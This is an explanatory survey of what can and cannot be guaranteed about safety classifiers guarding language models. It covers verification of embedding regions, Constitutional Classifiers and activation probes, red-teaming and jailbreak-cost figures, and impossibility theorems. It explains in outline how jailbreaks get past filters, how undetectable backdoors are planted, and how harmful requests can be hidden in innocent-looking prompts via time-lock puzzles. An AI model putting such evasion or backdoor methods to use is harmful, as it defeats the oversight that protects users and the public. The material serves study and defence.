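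Part of the difficulty comes from requiring one sample size to be large enough for every problem in a family. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, drop this requirement and let the sample size depend on the problem. They show that several of the impossible cases then become learnable, and they give algorithms for them. But a team that doesn't know which problem it faces can't tell in advance how many examples it needs.

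## What is known about the safety classifiers that guard language models?

Companies that offer language models to the public often use safety classifiers to check what the user writes, what the model answers, or both. Most guarantees of correctness assume that every input has a fixed true label, but for these classifiers the true label of the same text can change.

### Why "harmful" is hard to specify

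In July 2026, Anthropic described what Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. High-risk dual use includes breaking into a company's systems to test its defences. Whether that is legitimate depends on who is doing it and what authorisation they have, and a prompt might not include either.

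The same category includes requests to find security flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. When a competitor releases a better model, some of those requests move into the low-risk category, so their correct classification changes even though nobody has altered the prompt or the classifier.

Even when the label is clear, nobody can list every text it applies to. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) give the example of a chatbot that must tell users it isn't human when they ask, as several proposed laws would require. "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" are two ways to ask this, but they share only the word "a". A filter for this question has to recognise every wording of it.

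### Boxes around paraphrases

One way to describe such a set of texts is to generate examples and draw a region around them. The benchmark *safeNLP*, which Casadio and others contributed to the verification competition VNN-COMP, does this in four steps, as Kaulen and colleagues describe:

1. Take a sentence that the filter must recognise, such as "Are you a Robot?".
2. Generate variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words, and by having the language model Vicuna rephrase the sentence.
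3. Use Sentence-BERT, a network designed to place similar sentences close together, to turn each variant into a point with 30 coordinates.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all the points, from the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate.

A verifier then has to prove that the classifier gives the right label at every point in the box. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and two outputs, or about 4,200 parameters. There are two versions, one for questions about whether the chatbot is human and one for medical questions. Casadio and the other designers trained both with an adversarial search inside the boxes to make them easier to verify. The benchmark has 1,080 boxes with a time limit of 20 seconds each, and the 2026 contest described by Ladner and colleagues still used it.

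Each proof covers every point in its box, including any paraphrases there that nobody generated. But it applies only to the small classifier and takes the output of the much larger Sentence-BERT as given.

Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between boxes and meanings the *embedding gap*. Most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence, and some may correspond to a sentence with a different meaning. For example, Vicuna rephrased a question about whether the chatbot was human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?". If that sentence falls in the box, the proof guarantees that the filter will misclassify it.

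A box can also miss genuine paraphrases. Suppose a box contains 21 variants of a sentence, and someone generates one more in the same way. For each coordinate, the new variant is equally likely to take any of the 22 places in the ranking, so it lies outside the old range with probability 2/22. If the coordinates are independent, the new variant falls inside the box with probability

(1 − 2/22)³⁰ = 6%.

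With 600 variants, the probability rises to about 90%, but the box is larger and harder to verify. Casadio and colleagues found this trade-off when they drew fixed-size regions around sentences. Small regions were easier to verify but contained few new sentences. Boxes fitted to paraphrases did better on both measures, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape.

### Boxes in the last hidden layer

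Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, moved the boxes inside the classifier. They trained three classifiers of harmful text, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each one converts a text into a list of numbers *x*, its last hidden layer, and then calculates a score

*f*(*x*) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

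Researchers ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each classifier and recorded the resulting points in its last hidden layer. They rotated the axes so that a box would fit more tightly around these points, drew the box, and checked whether every point inside the box scores above the classifier's threshold.

This check is exact and needs only one pass through the coordinates. Because σ always increases, the lowest score occurs where *w* · *x* + *b* is lowest. Each coordinate contributes separately to that sum, so the minimum is

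*z*_min = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*,

where *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the lower and upper ends of the box in coordinate *i*. Suppose there are two coordinates with weights 2 and −1, *b* is 0.5, and the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 2 in the second. Then *z*_min is 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5. The lowest score is σ(0.5) = 0.62, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would flag every point in the box.

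For all three classifiers, the single box contained points that scored below the threshold, which Kezins and colleagues call "safety holes". They also grouped the prompts into clusters and drew a smaller box around each cluster, but every set of boxes still had holes. They conclude that none of the classifiers offers a strict guarantee over the region of harmful prompts.

They also tried a probabilistic version, fitting one or more multidimensional bell curves to the 10,000 points and calculating how likely a random point drawn from them is to score above the threshold. The table compares this modelled coverage with the classifiers' results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts. The cautious threshold is the lowest score among the 100 harmful prompts, and for Llama it is the same as the usual threshold.

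| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught, usual threshold | Modelled coverage, usual threshold | Modelled coverage, cautious threshold | Harmless prompts flagged, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86 of 100 | 55% | 100% | 59 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 85 of 100 | 90% | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 of 100 | 80% | 80% | 3 of 100 |

BERT's perfect coverage at the cautious threshold therefore comes with false alarms on more than half of harmless prompts.

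### How much the holes prove

The single boxes were bound to fail because a box drawn around a set of points contains all of them, including those the classifier misses. Among the 10,000 toxic prompts, the lowest score was 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below the thresholds. These misses are real, but running the classifier on the prompts is enough to find them.

A box would probably fail even if the classifier caught every prompt. Suppose the last hidden layer has 768 coordinates, as in the standard version of BERT, and each contributes equally and independently to *z* = *w* · *x* + *b*. Suppose also that *z* follows a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of 10,000 prompts would then have a *z* of about 1.2 and a score of 0.76, so a threshold of 0.5 would catch them all. But the worst corner of the box combines the worst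 value that each coordinate took on any prompt, which gives a *z* of about −102, although no prompt lies near that corner.

A hole may therefore match no possible prompt. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can turn a point in the last hidden layer back into text. They cite the missed prompts as evidence that the holes are real, which is right for the single boxes. But the missed prompts don't show how many of the smaller boxes would have failed without their empty corners.

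The boxes also leave out many harmful prompts. When Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 prompts and tested them on 100 others, GPT-2's box contained 83% of the new prompts and Llama's contained 23%. They suggest that the larger model spreads its representations of harm more widely, but the ranking argument used for paraphrases implies a large drop from the number of coordinates alone. If the coordinates were independent, a box built from 9,900 points would contain about 86% of new points in 768 dimensions, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and 44% in Llama's 4,096.

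The modelled coverage is also hard to interpret. BERT's figure comes from a single bell curve, so it depends only on the average and spread of *z* across the 10,000 prompts. That curve gives 55% coverage, but BERT caught 86 of 100 test prompts from the same dataset at the same threshold. Counting how many new prompts the classifier catches would give a binomial bound on coverage without assuming a bell curve.

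The larger limitation is that the proof covers only the last layer, which is a weighted sum followed by σ. Nearly all of the separation between harmful and harmless text happens in the earlier layers. If they represent a harmful prompt in the same way as a harmless one, the harmful prompt lands outside the box and the proof doesn't apply to it, even if the box has no holes.

### An early attempt at very high reliability

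Kezins and colleagues note that the safety claims for the leading classifiers rest entirely on *red-teaming*, in which people try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. In an early project of this kind, in 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, used a deliberately simple definition of harm. They built a classifier to reject a language model's story continuations if anybody gets injured in them.

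On ordinary stories, Ziegler and colleagues' filter reduced the share of continuations with an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%. They used a very cautious threshold and found that it hardly affected the quality of the stories. Confirming a rate as low as 0.003% with 95% confidence takes about 100,000 random continuations with no misses.

They then paid contractors to find texts that fooled the classifier and trained it on those texts. Training raised the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 with a software tool built to help. The failure rate on ordinary stories did not change. The filter missed only about three continuations in 100,000, but one person searching for failures could still find one in under an hour on average.

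### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) guard full-scale language models. The "constitution" is a written description of what the classifiers should block and allow, and language models use it to generate training examples for them. In the 2025 design, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's answer as the model wrote it.

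The classifiers were mainly meant to prevent *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get past a model's safeguards on most harmful questions in a field. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version. None got answers to all ten test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, although some extracted part of the harmful information. But that version refused many harmless requests.

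A later, more practical version refused 0.38% of real traffic and raised computing costs by 23%. Anthropic reported that adding classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed from 86% to 4.4%, or about one in 23 (Blockchain.News, *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%*, 2026). The 4.4% is an average over the attempts in the test, so an attacker who picks the best method can do better.

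Further red-teaming found ways past this design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed a successor in three stages and tested each stage against attacks seeking answers to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

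| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Activation probe, then an exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

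The first change was to judge each answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless without the request that produced it. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that this cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half. The change also required more computation, because a larger model now had to check every answer.

The second change reduced computation by having a small classifier check every exchange and pass about 10% to a larger one. Because the small classifier never refuses an exchange itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

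### Using the model's own activations

The third change replaced the small classifier with a *linear probe*, which uses numbers that the guarded model has already calculated. As the model processes each token, it produces a list of internal activations ψ. The probe multiplies these by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total *z* into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*w* · ψ + *b*).

The probe uses the same kind of formula as the final layer that Kezins and colleagues verified, but applies it to activations from every layer of the guarded model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

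One odd token could trigger such a probe by accident, so training averages *z* over 16 consecutive tokens. If one token has a *z* of 8 and the other fifteen have −2, the average is −1.4 and the probability of harm is only 20%. In use, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens also helps keep a single token from triggering the probe.

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, which ordinary training would teach the probe to treat as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each position in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the probe's score at that position. A position with a *z* of 3 counts about 150 times as much as one with −2, so treating the harmless opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate because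 a single one would stop the model's answer.

On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a classifier built from the much larger model Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone, partly because they tended to make different mistakes. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based classifier. The decision on that traffic then depends on 0.55 times the probe's *z* plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Exchanges below the probe's threshold never reach the classifier, so the system misses any harmful ones among them, however good the classifier is.

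### What the red-teaming figures establish

False refusals are the best-measured part of the classifiers' behavior. In a trial on real traffic from December 2025, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been harmful, so the false refusal rate was at most 0.05%. That bound holds only for the distribution of traffic tested, and the rate can change with a new group of users or a new guarded model.

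The evidence on robustness is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the improvement over the 2025 design, which had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, could be due to luck. At that rate, the 198,000 queries made against the final system would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation also assumes that queries are independent, which they aren't, because red-teamers build on their earlier attempts. The questions and payments also changed between rounds.

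One group's search is also weak evidence of what others could find. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two exchange classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found a range of vulnerabilities in versions of these classifiers, before and after deployment.

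Some attacks make the model's answers worse even when they succeed. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Because the drop varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find methods that weaken the model less.

Neither these measurements nor a proof about the classifiers would cover traffic that bypasses them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractor chats did so for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

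### Checking conversations afterwards

Some misuse becomes visible only after the model has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. They add a short instruction for Claude to report whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

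On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is acceptable for choosing what to review but would be high for blocking. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, so the priority score is important for deciding which flagged conversations to review first.

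The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, not the share of all misuse that self-assessment catches. If both miss the same kind of conversation, the figure doesn't change. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

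### The cost of defeating a safeguard

A company's own tests don't allow a fair comparison with its competitors. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Its software automatically combined known attack techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using the software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

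| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

These figures cover all of a model's safeguards, including its training to refuse, so they don't isolate the classifiers. They differ widely between companies, with the same attacks costing over a hundred times as much against the best protected models as against the least protected. An attacker can choose which model to use, so the least protected one matters most for any task that all four can do.

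FAR.AI states that a model without a known universal jailbreak has no "certificate of safety". The estimates assume an attacker with little skill, and for some models expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. An attack that worked on half of the requests would not count, though it could still do harm. The $14,000 figure comes from one search method, and a better method could find a jailbreak for less.

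### Claude Fable 5 and the US government

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, because of a single reported weakness, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using the model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It considered the request a borderline case that its classifiers blocked only as a precaution.

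Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, after The Decoder suggested that officials might want a model nobody could hack. This is a judgement, not a theorem, although there are proofs that some kinds of filter can fail. Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks take a lot of effort to find and to limit what they expose, rather than to prevent them all.

The safety margin serves the second purpose. Because the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, an attacker who gets slightly past them may reach only those requests. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin provides no local guarantee, because nobody has shown that a prompt must change by some minimum amount to cross it. One unusual prompt could in principle cross it completely.

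Anthropic also trained a new classifier on the reported technique, and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during routine programming. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

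The 99% figure is a measured success rate for one technique, whereas erase-and-check is certain to block every prompt in a stated set. SmoothLLM's certificate is weaker, but the assumption it depends on is explicit. Anthropic adds that the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. That would limit the harm, but it isn't a guarantee about the classifier.

### A scale for severity

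If some jailbreaks are bound to succeed, companies and governments need a way to decide which ones require action. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* scale. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

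- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would be.

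Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, even though the model and its classifier would have failed in the same way.

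## Which guarantees are impossible or infeasible?

Anthropic doubts that any model can be fully robust to jailbreaks. This is a judgement, but some narrower claims have been proved. For example, verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, and no method can usefully guarantee coverage at every individual input. Other theorems rule out robust classifiers, efficient ways of finding them, or reliable filters, each under assumptions that real systems may not meet.

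### Distributions that make every classifier fragile

For some input distributions, no classifier can be robust. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth generator turns *d* independent standard Gaussian numbers into an image, where smooth means that moving the list of numbers by a distance η moves the image by at most *L*η.

Any classifier of these images also divides the space of Gaussian numbers into regions, one for each class. If no class has more than half the probability, everything outside a given class has at least half. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, most points are then close to a region with a different answer. The share of images whose answer changes within a distance *L*η is at least

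1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/2).

Suppose *L* is 1, *d* is 10,000 and a typical image has length √*d* = 100. A change of length η = 2, or 2% of the image's length, can then flip any classifier's answer on 83% of images. If two classifiers disagree on only 2% of images and no class is too large, then on at least 79% of images a single change of this size flips both classifiers' answers.

The argument also applies to the true labels, since they also divide the images into classes, so the theorem doesn't show that the new answer is wrong. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision withstands small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with very many inputs. The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between differently labelled images are also evidence against a continuous generator, which would have to produce images between a cat and a dog.

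Even where the assumption roughly holds, current networks are far less robust than the theorem allows. Using a trained generator with *d* = 100 as a stand-in for CIFAR10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a change of 10% of an image's length must be enough to flip the answer on at least a quarter of images. For an adversarially trained network, a change one-fiftieth of that size (0.2%) was enough.

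Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assume instead that images are spread widely over the cube of possible pixel values. Let *U* be the highest density of a class, compared with a uniform distribution. If the classifier assigns that class to at most half the cube, the share of its images that are misclassified or lie within a Euclidean distance ε of another answer is at least

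1 − *U* e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For uniformly random images, *U* is 1, and the share at ε = 1 is 99.97%. The formula doesn't include the number of pixels, although opposite corners of the cube are 388 apart for a 224 by 224 colour image.

A classifier can count as fragile even if it never makes a mistake. For example, suppose an image is defined as "bright" when its average value is above one half, and a classifier applies exactly this rule. The average of a uniformly random image is so close to one half that a change of length 0.3 is typically enough to cross the boundary. Crossing it changes the true label as well as the classifier's output, so the classifier is still correct.

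Real images are much more concentrated. Suppose a class of 32-by-32 colour images filled a box covering half the range of each of the 3,072 numbers. *U* would be 2^3072, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for changes shorter than 18.4, more than ten times the length the usual CIFAR10 limit allows.

Having more pixels does not by itself make images easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues replaced each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of identical pixels and proved that the best achievable robustness grows in proportion to the image's side length. CIFAR10 images have about as many pixel values as MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, but networks trained on CIFAR10 were far easier to fool. They attribute this partly to the greater variety of CIFAR10 images. They call the question whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the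 attacker's strength and the measure of distance. A classifier that is allowed to abstain can also avoid the theorem's limit.

If adversarial examples are defined as actual errors, a classifier that makes no errors has none. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), a version of Gilmer and colleagues' study of concentric spheres, therefore argues that similar impossibility results for other data would mean only that a robust classifier has to generalise better, not that defence is impossible.

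### Robust classifiers that are too hard to find

Even if a robust classifier exists, finding it may take too much data or too much computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, argue that computation is the more likely obstacle. The counting argument that bounds ordinary error for a finite set of classifiers also bounds robust error. If a set of 2^*d* candidates includes a robust one, a number of examples proportional to *d* is therefore enough to pick a robust one, but checking every candidate takes time exponential in *d*.

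Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task where a large family of algorithms can't avoid checking them all. The inputs look like Gaussian noise in *d* dimensions, except along a few hidden directions. Along those directions, each class clusters around regularly spaced values that alternate with the other class's. Someone who knows the directions can tell the classes apart even after a sizeable perturbation. But both patterns match a Gaussian in mean, variance and some higher moments, so simple averages don't reveal the patterns.

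The proof covers algorithms that learn only from *statistical queries*, which return approximate averages over the data. Most common training methods, including gradient descent, work this way. Each query can rule out only a tiny fraction of the possible hidden directions, so the learner needs exponentially many queries.

Bubeck and colleagues make ordinary learning easy by adding a number to each input that is 0 for one class and a small value ρ for the other. A linear classifier can use this number to predict the label almost perfectly. An attacker who can change the input by more than ρ can erase this difference, and the learner must then solve the original hard problem.

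*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that, under a cryptographic assumption, even efficient algorithms that don't rely on averages can fail to learn a robust classifier that exists. One class consists of random bits and the other of bits from a generator that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. Most random strings are far from any string the generator can produce. If 500-bit seeds give 1,000-bit strings, fewer than one random string in two billion is within 100 bit flips of any string the generator can produce. A very robust classifier therefore exists, and anyone who knows the two secret primes behind the generator can run it quickly. Without the primes, no efficient algorithm can learn to do much better than guessing, as long as it is hard to recognise squares modulo a product of two unknown large primes.

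These theorems rule out a general method that finds a robust classifier whenever one exists. They don't show that robust classifiers are out of reach for image recognition or harm detection, because the tasks in the proofs hide the correct label behind a secret key and these tasks don't. Bubeck and colleagues consider natural distributions the most important open question, and note that there is no agreement on what a natural distribution of images is.

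### Backdoors that no test can detect

In these results the trainer is honest. A dishonest trainer can build in a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key flip the classifier's answer by changing an input slightly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a seller who could then charge applicants for advice on which digits of the requested amount to change.

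One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a check to the network that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the normal answer. In an image, the lowest bits of 512 colour values could hold a 512-bit signature, changing each value by at most one brightness step.

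Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even with access to the weights. This assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Someone who reads the weights might still notice that the network contains a signature check.

A second construction also hides the backdoor from anyone who inspects the weights. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of cosine units whose incoming weights stay at their random starting values. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but chooses starting weights that only look random. Adding the key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every hidden unit changes sign, and so does the network's answer. Telling these weights from random ones would require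 solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

If the lattice assumption holds, no efficient, sound verifier can usually certify honest networks of this kind at the backdoor's distance. Such a verifier would have to reject the backdoored networks, because every input to them has an adversarial example. It would then be able to detect the backdoor, which the assumption rules out. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness. The result doesn't invalidate any certificate that a sound verifier does issue, and it concerns an unusual kind of network. Whether this kind of backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent is an open question.

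### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Randomised smoothing avoids this obstacle because its certificate for the vote holds even if the base network was trained maliciously. If the noise is large compared with the change the backdoor requires, the key no longer flips the answer. But a trainer who knows the noise level can build a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding more noise reduces accuracy.

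Smoothing can also certify a wrong answer if the vote is already wrong at the original input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a malicious trainer can mislabel the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input. Accuracy tests don't reveal the change because the neighbourhood has so little probability.

One solution is to query the model at random inputs far from the suspicious one. Suppose inputs are strings of bits, and the true label is "odd" or "even" according to the number of ones in certain positions. To label a string *x*, a program draws a random string *u*, then makes a second string by flipping the bits of *u* wherever *x* has a one. The true label of *x* is "odd" exactly when the true labels of these two strings differ, so the program compares the model's answers on them. Each string on its own is uniformly random, so if the model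 errs on 1% of inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time, whatever the model does at *x*. Repeating this with new random strings and taking a majority vote makes an error even less likely.

This removes the effect of a backdoor without trying to detect it. The 2024 paper proves similar results for labels that are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain functions of bits. It also proves that no such method works for every distribution, because the defender has to know how the labels of different inputs are related. Nobody knows such a relation for harmful prompts.

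In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that attackers who can only plant labelled examples in the training data, without changing the weights or the random starting values, can't install a trigger that is too hard for a defender to learn. If training can pick up the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can recover the rule by running the same training. Kaneko tested two kinds of secret-key trigger on four language models. For the learnable kind, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together, while for the other kind both stayed at chance. The defender still needs labelled examples of triggers, and obtaining them may be the main difficulty.

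### Prompts that a filter cannot recognise

A company that doesn't fully trust a language model might use a separate filter to block harmful prompts. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to create but takes a known number of consecutive steps to solve. The attacker multiplies two secret primes *p* and *q* to get *n* and picks a number *r*. The solution is the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*. As far as anyone knows, people without the primes have to square *t* times in a row, starting from *r*, and extra processors don't help. The attacker knows the primes, so they can first replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder on division by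 (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). With primes 7 and 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the exponent shrinks from 1,024 to 4, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16.

An attack then has three steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. The attacker runs a program that writes innocent prompts, but uses these bits in place of its random choices. For example, two bits can pick one of four equally likely next words.
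3. The language model works out which bits produced the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The disguised prompts have almost the same distribution as innocent ones, so a filter can't block them without also blocking innocent prompts. A filter with enough time could solve the puzzle too, so the theorem assumes the filter has less computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model, and developers would then have to align the filter. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result holds for every polynomial-time filter and assumes only that one-way functions exist.

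The theorem shows only that such a model exists. Ordinary models don't search prompts for hidden puzzles and act on what they find. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived but note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves used one such weakness to steal over $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain platform.

The theorem also applies only to hidden prompts. If the model answers in plain language, a filter on its output might still catch the harmful answer. A separate theorem covers output filters, even ones that run longer than the model, but it assumes a kind of harm that no efficient program can recognise. In the proof, an output counts as harmful if it contains a puzzle that decodes to something harmful.

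These results don't cover monitors that read the model's internals. In the third step, the model has to decrypt the request before acting on it, so the request may then be readable in its activations, where a monitor could find it without solving the puzzle. Anthropic's linear probes read activations, but no theorem guarantees that a probe would recognise the request, since the model might represent it in an unfamiliar form.

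### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want guarantees about what an AI system does to the world, as well as about its outputs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose three components for such guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

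They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so it doesn't cover harm caused by effects the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to include every relevant effect and to err on the side of caution where it is uncertain. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that this is feasible. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even with such rules, measuring the world accurately enough to derive strong guarantees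 would be very hard.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied that the laws of everyday physics are known and that engineers already have formal models of their fields. He would also design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. His main aim is to protect infrastructure, for example by proving that hardware can't leak its cryptographic keys. An untrusted AI could supply a design and a proof, and a simple trusted program would check the proof.

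Another commenter accepted that one can prove a program free of certain bugs, but asked how to specify that its normal-looking requests won't trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. The proof would have to cover every way the rest of the world might break. Others objected that knowing the fundamental laws isn't enough, since engineers usually rely on measurements to model things as familiar as freezing water.

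The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that proofs about biology are far beyond the state of the art and that verified software is no substitute for work on the safety of general AI systems. In another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, also a co-author of the proposal, describes extracting an addition algorithm from a trained network and proving it correct for all numbers. He argues that the law should ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it bans the sale of drugs without them.

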